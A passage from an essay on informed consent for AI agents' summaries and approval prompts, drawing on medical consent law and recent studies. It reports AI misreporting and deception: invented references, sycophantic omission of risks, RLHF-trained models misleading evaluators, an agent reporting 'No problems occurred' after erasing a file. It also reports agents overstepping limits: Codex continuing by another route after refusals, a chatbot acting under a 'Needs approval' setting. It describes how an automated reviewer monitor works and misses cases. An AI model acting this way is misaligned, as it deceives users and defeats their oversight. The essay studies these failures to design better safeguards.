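The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates are historical. The test was also strict, because it counted a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such generalisations are sometimes justified, but they treated the original text as the standard.

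A later study suggests that the wording affects readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate research conclusions, including unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Compared with most scientists, lay readers thought these statements applied to more people and were more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a sentence with unstated limits that neither the agent nor the patient applies.

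Sometimes the source already overstates its results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models could recognise spin in medical abstracts when asked, but still passed it on in plain-language versions. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, the one model it tested judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. An agent that describes a study to a patient should read the whole paper if it can.

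Simple instructions and settings do not reliably prevent distortion, so somebody still has to check the finished text. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. In tests by Belem and colleagues, prompts reduced distorted certainty but did not eliminate it. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer broad conclusions when they set models to produce their most predictable output, but Belem and colleagues found that a similar setting increased distortion.

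### Plain language and invented references

Researchers have also tested AI text written specifically for consent. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, 28 of them on consent documents or written answers to patients' questions. Most of these used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the results come from early systems.

Doctors generally rated the material as accurate, but it could still be incomplete. In a study of 30 questions about eye surgery, GPT-4 scored 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, yet its answers lacked information on adverse events. In another study, spinal surgeons found nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions very understandable. The answers added details missing from the standard consent form but covered only 48 percent of its content. They were not meant to replace the form, but a patient who found them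 clear might not think to read it.

Much of the text was also too difficult. Health educators recommend writing at or below an eighth-grade level, which a typical American thirteen- or fourteen-year-old can read. Copilot, the most readable of four chatbots in one comparison, wrote at a tenth- to eleventh-grade level. These grades come from formulas that count syllables and words per sentence, and they don't always match readers' experience. In a study of prostate cancer treatment, 94 percent of patients found GPT-4's answers easy to understand despite their poor readability score.

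A model can write more simply on request, but the simpler text may be lower in quality. When researchers had ChatGPT simplify its answers about ear, nose and throat operations, the text became 43.6 percent more readable, but its quality fell by 11.6 percent. That study used only six questions. In a larger study, with 79 questions about urology, simplification lowered the reading level from twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth while quality remained high. Simplification therefore doesn't have to lower quality, but a good readability score can't show whether it did.

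The review also describes a study in which GPT-4 answered 50 questions about knee replacement and gave 27 references, ten of which (37 percent) it had made up. An invented reference harms consent even when the claim is true, because it gives the patient a false reason to trust the claim and no way to check it. Before sending a summary, an agent should open every source it cites and find the passage that supports the claim.

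Models can invent events as well as references. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products had written from 142 medical consultations. Nearly a third of the notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

### Order, tone and what the person hopes to hear

A summary can contain every important fact and still steer the reader. "Most people feel much better afterwards, and serious complications such as paralysis affect only 1 percent" tells Tomas the risk, but the word "only" presents it as small. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue in *Accountability for large language models in health care* that such framing can have a stronger effect when the text sounds confident and seems complete. They want hospitals to tell patients when AI has shaped the order and emphasis of consent information.

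*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of this kind in summaries of news interviews and product reviews. The summaries differed from the source in overall sentiment in 21.86 percent of cases and gave too much weight to the beginning of the source in 5.94 percent. The models tested were small or old, and they did not always make things sound better. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Too much weight on the beginning would matter in a summary of a surgeon's letter that describes the benefits on the first page and the risks on the second.

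In a study included in the review by Dababneh and colleagues, AI leaflets about pain medicines had a more positive tone than traditional ones. A friendly tone may help a nervous patient keep reading, but it becomes a problem when it makes a danger seem smaller than the figures show. A neutral version would give the benefit and the risk together, in the same units: "Out of 100 patients, about 70 get relief and about 1 ends up paralysed."

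The agent may also adjust its account to what the person seems to want to hear, a tendency of language models called sycophancy. If Tomas writes, "I've booked the operation and I'm terrified, please tell me it's routine," an agent can please him by leaving out the risk of paralysis. Spence reassured Jerry Canterbury's mother in much the same way.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. People in those situations most need the numbers. The study did not test document summaries, but a developer could easily do so by giving the agent the same letter several times, with messages from an eager patient, a doubtful one and a frightened one. The agent may vary its tone, but all three patients should learn about the paralysis.

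### Scoring a summary against its source

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes some researchers' view that language models have largely solved summarisation. It explains that this view rests on people preferring AI summaries, AI judges ranking them above human ones, and counts showing fewer hallucinations. But AI judges may favour their own kind of writing, it argues, and some counts treat helpful background added by a human writer as fabrication. Preference is also the wrong measure for consent, since Tomas might well prefer a summary that doesn't mention paralysis.

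A better check starts from the source:

1. Before reading the summary, list the material facts in the source, including their figures and qualifications.
2. Give each fact a weight: 3 if it could change the decision by itself, 2 if it could do so together with other facts, and 1 if it mainly helps the person to plan.
3. Mark each fact as present, distorted or missing. A fact is distorted if the reader would get the wrong amount, certainty or scope.
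4. Add up the weights of the facts that are present and divide by the total weight. The result is the coverage score.
5. Reject the summary if any fact with a weight of 3 is distorted or missing, whatever the score.
6. Trace every statement and reference in the summary back to the source, to catch anything the agent invented.
7. Have a second reader score a sample independently, and settle disagreements by returning to the source.

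The list has to come first because nothing in a fluent summary prompts the reader to ask what is missing. AI checkers have particular trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of good notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in another 202. Eight designs of AI judge then scored the notes. The judges ranked the flawed copy below the original 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one had been removed. These figures count ties as half, and chance would give 50 percent. The judge that Fox's company uses in production scored 52 percent on omissions.

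Rewording the judges' instructions did not make them detect omissions well enough to be useful. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the version that caught the most omissions still found only 36.9 percent of them and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. Human reviewers also need help. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

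The letter to Tomas shows why the procedure needs a separate rule for critical facts. Suppose the surgeon's full letter contains ten material facts, and two agents summarise it:

| Fact in the letter | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 in 100 patients get relief | 3 | Present | Present |
| About 1 in 100 ends up paralysed | 3 | Missing | Present |
| Physiotherapy may work as well for recent pain | 3 | Present | Present |
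| Without treatment, the pain will probably continue | 2 | Present | Present |
| About 5 in 100 need a second operation | 2 | Present | Present |
| The operation requires a general anaesthetic | 1 | Present | Present |
| Recovery takes six weeks off work | 1 | Present | Present |
| The hospital stay is three nights | 1 | Present | Missing |
| Patients may not drive for four weeks | 1 | Present | Missing |
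| There is a scan after three months | 1 | Present | Missing |
| **Facts present** | | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Coverage score** | | 15 of 18 (83%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

Summary A scores higher on a simple count of facts. Weighting the facts gives the two summaries equal scores, even though A omits the risk of paralysis and B omits only practical details that Tomas can learn later. Raising the weight of the paralysis risk to 10 would put B ahead, but someone could still make up for that omission by adding enough minor facts, so only the rule in step 5 reliably rejects A.

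Averaging over many patients hides the problem even more. If an agent leaves out the risk of paralysis for one patient in 20 and makes no other mistakes, its average coverage is above 99 percent, but 50 out of 1,000 patients would agree to surgery without hearing of that risk. A developer should therefore report how many summaries failed on a critical fact, alongside the average.

This score gives no credit for distorted facts. One scale in the review by Dababneh and colleagues goes further by scoring incorrect information (0) below absent information (1). This ranking makes sense because a patient who is told nothing about paralysis might ask about it, whereas one who reads "a slight risk of temporary numbness" probably won't. For subtler distortions, *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers a set of questions, such as whether a summary presents a preliminary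 finding as an established fact.

The second reader matters because people and models disagree about what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was only 0.18 on kappa, a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a written rubric it was 0.66, but the graders and the details also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. It is sensible to write down what earns a 3 before anyone starts scoring.

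Nobody can check every summary by hand. Software built by Lin and colleagues checks one in under 20 seconds for 3 to 13 cents. It learned which facts matter from the sentences clinicians included in their own summaries of 5,000 hospital stays. This is practical for doctors writing to other doctors, but it is a poor way to decide how much each fact matters for consent. It makes professional custom the standard of disclosure, which the court in *Canterbury* refused to do. Clinicians' notes also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

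### What training rewards

Checks like these catch bad summaries after an agent has written them, but training can also affect how often agents write bad summaries. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't see what an answer leaves out, the model can score higher by being more convincing instead of more accurate.

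Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare the model's accuracy with the evaluators' approval before and after training.

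| Measure | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become lazier. Instead, the trained model chose or invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

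The models were small by today's standards, and three minutes is very little time for such a long passage. But patients and customers also make quick judgments about long documents, so the conditions were fairly close to those in which people use agents.

Later evidence is consistent with the experiment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited such behaviour. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study in which models favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters' preference for confident answers contributes to overgeneralisation, but they did not test this.

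Developers can reward complete disclosure instead of approval, for example by using the coverage score. If the trainers write the source documents, they will know every material fact in advance. But an agent could get full marks by including everything, which would give Tomas another two-page letter. The penalty for omissions must also be larger if the checker misses some of them. Suppose leaving out the paralysis raises the agent's approval rating by one point, and the checker catches 37 percent of omissions. The penalty for each one it catches must then exceed 2.7 points, or the agent will still gain on average by leaving facts out. If the agent learns which omissions the checker never catches, no penalty will deter those omissions.

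Another option is to reward legibility, meaning text that a reader can easily follow and check. This would have counted against the tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But on the reading questions, the trained model misled people partly by arguing more coherently, so rewarding clear prose alone might have made things worse. It could also favor a summary that leaves out the paralysis, since that summary would be shorter and easier to read.

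A developer could also ask Tomas to rate the summary once he knows more. He should do this before the operation, after an independent doctor has gone through the full letter with him. A rating based only on how his operation went would be misleading, because 99 patients in 100 escape paralysis and many of them would happily endorse a summary that hid the risk. Injured patients may judge it too harshly, as the court in *Himes* feared.

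Of these rewards, informed endorsement is closest to the purpose of consent, because Tomas judges whether the agent told him what he needed for his own decision. But it is slow and expensive. People who have already decided may defend the summary that persuaded them, and the rating means little if the agent also supplied the later information.

The rewards work better in combination. A summary that distorts or omits a critical fact should get no reward, however clear it is. Summaries that pass this test should get more reward the easier they are for readers to follow and check. Ratings from well-informed patients will probably be too scarce to train on directly, but they can be used to correct the weights given to facts. If several self-employed patients say they would have put off surgery if they had known about the six weeks off work, that fact's weight should be higher than 1.

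## Asking for approval without wearing the principal out

A complete and accurate summary doesn't help a person give informed consent if they click "yes" without reading it. An office manager who answers thirty approval prompts a day may well start doing that. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask for approval before running commands or changing files.

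### What a yes is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent.

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Their responses to dangerous requests are more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more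 prompts.

A yes is good evidence of consent only if people say yes much more often to things they want than to things they don't. The testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. If they approved 99 percent of safe ones, a yes would be only 1.15 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (0.99 ÷ 0.864). After 50 prompts, the ratio would be about 1.04, close to the ratio of 1 at which a yes is no evidence that a command is safe.

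The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an office manager would be. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the post announced that automated review would replace most prompts by default. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were the same throughout. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

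### Habit, hurry and unreadable commands

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these requests, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, fewer than half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the point of using an agent.

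The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, and they probably made themselves sound more careful than they are. Seventy percent said they pay close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with what Anthropic's testers did. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access to the system. If that is true, people still have some attention to give, and an agent that asks about every trivial step uses it up.

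Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 105 of them, problems with users' review contributed to the misuse. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the prompt did not tell them enough to decide in 31 (some reports involved both). One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

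Another example in the paper comes from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex responded with a dense line of code and asked whether to run it. It could have described the whole effect in one sentence: "Change 'hello' to 'replaced' in the file foo, which is outside your project." One option was to approve the command and stop being asked about edits of that kind. Since the user had already requested the change, answering the prompt mostly got them used to clicking "yes".

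Among the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40 percent described permanently losing some or all of them. People rarely post about deletions that went well, so the collection shows ways that approval can fail but is not a reliable measure of how often it does.

### Each action or the whole plan

Asking about every action lets the person see the particular file or recipient just before anything happens. That is the right moment to ask about a single serious step, such as closing the clinic's old booking account, but asking about hundreds of small steps produces the clicking that Anthropic measured.

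People seem to treat plans differently from individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of permission requests. Some of that gap probably has nothing to do with attention, since a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting one may only mean "change step four". But the gap does suggest that people read plans and form a view of them. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, so a person can notice, for example, that the agent would delete the originals before checking the copies.

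Before a series of experiments, a laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows the scientist a card listing the objective, the samples it may use, the number of injections it may make and the method. Once the scientist approves the card, the software checks every step against it instead of asking again.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If nothing holds the agent to the plan, the person may have approved one thing and got another. An agent that needs to depart from the plan should ask for approval again and show only what has changed.

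Long tasks may need more than one stop for approval. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Eighty-one percent preferred checking along the way to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time that way. The researchers placed the checks where they would save the most time, weighing the time lost to an interruption against the time needed to redo work. For consent, the agent must also stop before any irreversible step, even if that makes the task slower.

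### Standing rules that mostly say "ask"

A standing permission avoids most prompts by approving a class of actions in advance. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter their own permissions, and before submitting any job.

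Experts set those limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people outside the software industry could protect themselves with their own rules. In a preregistered experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

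One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that the person had not requested. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
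|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule writers felt no less in control, and they saw fewer prompts than the people who judged each action, though writing the rules took up much of the time they saved.

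Of this group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the person each time. People approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule.

Yan could not determine why these participants approved so much. Having written rules may have made them feel protected. The most cautious people may also have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less even when automatic refusals are counted as blocks.

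The groups were not perfectly comparable because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants recruited before that. A more serious problem is that the four categories were very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that participants had asked for, so "ask" was often a sensible choice. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against broad rules than against limits like Ruth's, which capped the price and length of a phone contract. Broad categories don't fully explain the result, though, since 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" when "never" would have blocked every unrequested look at private information without stopping any necessary action.

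Software could instead infer rules from what people approve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent should stop asking about them. This is harmless for web searches but unsafe as a general method. Someone who approves 97 percent of requests out of habit has about a 74 percent chance of approving any ten in a row, so the software would soon treat the habit as permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Yan suggests a better approach, in which the software proposes a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and asks the user to confirm it.

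People also need to be able to take a permission back. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found no way within the Claude Cowork app, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

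### Letting software review the actions

In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model reviews Claude's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user makes the decisions again. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot argue it into a bad decision.

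In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it let through, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

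In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that engineers examined, it had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

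Some commercial agents also make it unclear which decisions are the person's and which are the software's. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes acted without asking. It created an email draft, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but someone who chooses that setting could reasonably believe that the chatbot won't act without their approval.

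Automated review also doesn't stop people from approving unrequested actions. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every such action to a person, and people approved nearly half of them.

### Consent or protection

| Way of asking | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Does it yield consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The person sees the exact action just before it happens | Attention falls as prompts pile up | Yes, if prompts are rare and state the effect |
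| Approval of a plan | People question plans more, and can see how the steps fit together | The agent may depart from the plan | Yes, for the steps described, if software enforces them |
| Standing permission with limits | Few interruptions, and a worst case known in advance | People write rules that are too broad or that settle nothing | Yes, within limits the person understood and can withdraw |
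| Automated review with escalation | It catches more dangerous commands and does not tire | It guesses what the person would allow | Only for what it escalates; otherwise it is protection |

For most small actions, protection is all anyone needs. The office manager loses nothing if software checks a thousand file reads that she never hears about. She can also give standing permission for the arrangement as a whole, as long as someone tells her what the reviewer looks for and that it misses some dangerous actions. It is harder to say that people have agreed when a company makes automated review the default and they never change the setting.

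Protection from damage cannot replace consent when a decision depends on the manager's own judgment. A reviewer that looks for damage might pass an email apologising to a customer because it doesn't delete or leak anything, even though the manager may have had good reasons not to admit fault. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business runs on.

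The methods work best together. The manager can approve a plan for tidying the drive and set limits on which folders the agent may touch. Software can enforce both and watch for dangerous commands. The agent then needs to interrupt her only for decisions that call for escalation, such as whether to delete files permanently. If that reduces thirty prompts a day to two, she has time to read both.

### What a prompt should tell the person

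Fewer prompts will not help if the remaining ones are uninformative. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what approval prompts should include. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

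Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column below is the approval rate for legitimate requests divided by the rate for forbidden ones, so a higher number means approval is better evidence that a request is legitimate.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Ratio |
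|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals. That benefit is uncertain because each group had only twenty people, and the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. Organising the facts this way made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either version. Reviewers also expected trouble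 because half the requests were bad, so people who see one bad request in a thousand will probably do worse.

The better prompts took about twice as long to read as the short description, which is another reason to ask less often. Few people will spend half a minute on each of thirty prompts.

Together with the disclosure rules from medicine, these studies suggest that a prompt should begin with the person's own instruction and then state:

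1. **The effect.** It should say what will be different afterwards, in ordinary words and with numbers. The command itself can sit behind a link.
2. **Who is affected.** This includes colleagues, customers and anyone who will receive the data.
3. **Whether it can be undone.** If it can, the prompt should say how and until when. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider this as well as the type of action.
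4. **The alternatives, including doing nothing.** A doctor has to disclose these under *Canterbury*, and without them a person can only accept or obstruct.
5. **What the agent does not know.** A check it skipped may matter more than any it made.

The facts in an approval request should come from records that the agent does not write. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Hossain and colleagues take their statements about consequences from a separate monitor and link each one to the events behind it. The monitor found 107 of 120 violations in a test, so a request based on independent records can still be incomplete.

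A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. A person who refuses a request should be able to choose between "not this way" and "don't do this at all".

### Rewriting "Delete 412 duplicate files?"

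The office manager's prompt contained only those four words and two buttons. With some invented details filled in, a better version might read:

> You asked me to tidy the shared drive. I found 412 files that look like duplicates, and I'd like to delete them.
>
> They belong to nine people in sales and accounts. Priya edited one of them, "Autumn budget", this morning.
>
> You would not be able to get them back, because last night's backup failed.
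>
> I compared names and sizes but not contents, so some may not be duplicates.
>
> I could instead move them to a holding folder for 30 days. Leaving them where they are would do no harm, as the drive is only half full.
>
> **Move to holding folder · Delete permanently · Leave them for now · Don't touch these files**

The request takes perhaps half a minute to read. The manager now knows about the failed backup and Priya's edit, and she can see that she doesn't have to decide today. The wording doesn't push her towards deletion, and no button is labelled simply "OK".

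Few managers would choose permanent deletion after reading this, which suggests that the agent should not have proposed it. The agent could have compared the files' contents itself and used the holding folder from the start. If the manager had already agreed to reversible tidying, the agent would not have needed to interrupt her.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user has seen them and decides whether to keep them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user also reviews what the agent has done rather than a prediction of what it will do. But a file system can't undo a sent email or the disclosure of a password, so YoloFS still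 asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

### Keeping the approver alert

Even two good prompts a day can become routine. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper draws partly on early research and personal accounts, but Anthropic's figures on long sessions are consistent with their argument. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating reviewers, and asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also warn developers against training agents on approvals given by tired people.

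Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. An organisation could occasionally send the office manager a test request, such as one to delete the payroll folder, that does nothing if she approves it. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. The organisation should therefore tell her beforehand that such tests happen, and keep the results out of her performance review. If she approves the deletion, the organisation should first check how many prompts she had already answered that day.

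## Testing whether the principal understood

A manager who refuses a planted request to delete the payroll folder has shown that she read the request. She could read every prompt that carefully and still be wrong about what would happen if she approved it. The only way to find out is to ask her to explain the consequences. Doctors and medical researchers have been checking patients' understanding with such questions for decades, and an agent's developer can learn from their methods and mistakes.

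### Explaining it back

In a teach-back, the person explains the decision in their own words, and whoever gave the explanation corrects any errors and asks again. Suppose Tomas's surgeon has explained her letter about the laminectomy to him. She says, "I want to check that I explained this properly. What will you tell your brother about the operation?" Tomas says that it usually works, though his legs might be numb for a while. He has understood the benefit but mistaken the risk of permanent paralysis for one of temporary numbness. The surgeon explains the risk in different words, then asks him to describe it again. If she had asked only "Do you understand?", he would probably have said yes.

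Presenting the question as a check on the explanation makes it easier for a patient to admit confusion. The listener still has to judge the answer, because a patient can repeat "one in a hundred" without having thought about what it would mean to be the one. A good listener then asks how the patient would manage at home if it happened.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) adds that a completed teach-back does not by itself show that a patient has the capacity to decide or is choosing freely. Tomas might describe the operation perfectly but agree to it only because his family insists.

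### Quizzes with a second try

Quizzes take less skill to run, and software can give them to thousands of people. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and then answered six questions without looking back at it. Five right answers counted as a pass.

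Most parents failed at the first attempt. The best design showed seven short illustrated slides after the policy, but only 41.7 percent passed. After statistical correction, its pass rate was not reliably better than that of plain text.

In three of the designs, parents who failed the quiz learned which of their answers were wrong, but not the correct ones. They then reviewed the material and retook the quiz, and about two thirds improved their score. In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3 percent of those who had failed did so. A click on "I agree" is therefore very weak evidence of understanding. But a quiz alone cannot show whether these parents would still have agreed if they had understood the policy.

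### Three research instruments

Clinical trial researchers have developed standard instruments to compare results across studies. Steven Joffe and colleagues published the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) for cancer trials in 2001. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), a structured interview. Dilip Jeste and colleagues designed the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), a much shorter screening test, and first tried it with people who had schizophrenia.

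| Instrument | What it measures | Scoring | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIC | Knowledge of the trial (20 statements) and how well people think they understand it (14 questions) | Each part from 0 to 100, with half credit for "unsure" in the knowledge part | Whether people can reason with what they know |
| UBACC | Understanding, appreciation and reasoning, in about five minutes | Ten questions worth 0 to 2 each, for a total of 20 | Detail: a low score is a reason for a fuller assessment, not proof of incapacity |
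| MacCAT-CR | Understanding (0–26), appreciation (0–6), reasoning (0–8) and expressing a choice (0–2) | A trained interviewer scores each ability separately, with no overall pass mark | Little about the person, but it takes 15 to 20 minutes and needs tailoring to each study |

Appreciation means applying the information to oneself. A volunteer who understands that a computer assigns treatments at random lacks appreciation if she still believes that her own doctor will make sure she gets the better treatment. An agent's user can make the same mistake. Nadia, for example, might know that the old booking service erases closed accounts without realising that this includes her clinic's records.

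The QuIC's two parts are useful because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In the survey of cancer patients that Millum and Bromwich cite, which used the QuIC, most patients did not realise that their treatment was unproven, yet 90 percent were satisfied with the consent process.

These instruments test only how well people understood the information they were given, so a patient can get a perfect score even if the consent form omitted a serious risk. This limitation matters more for agents than for hospitals, because an ethics committee has usually checked the form used in a hospital trial, but nobody has checked a summary that an agent has just written. The questions therefore have to be based on the original source rather than the agent's summary.

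### What raises scores

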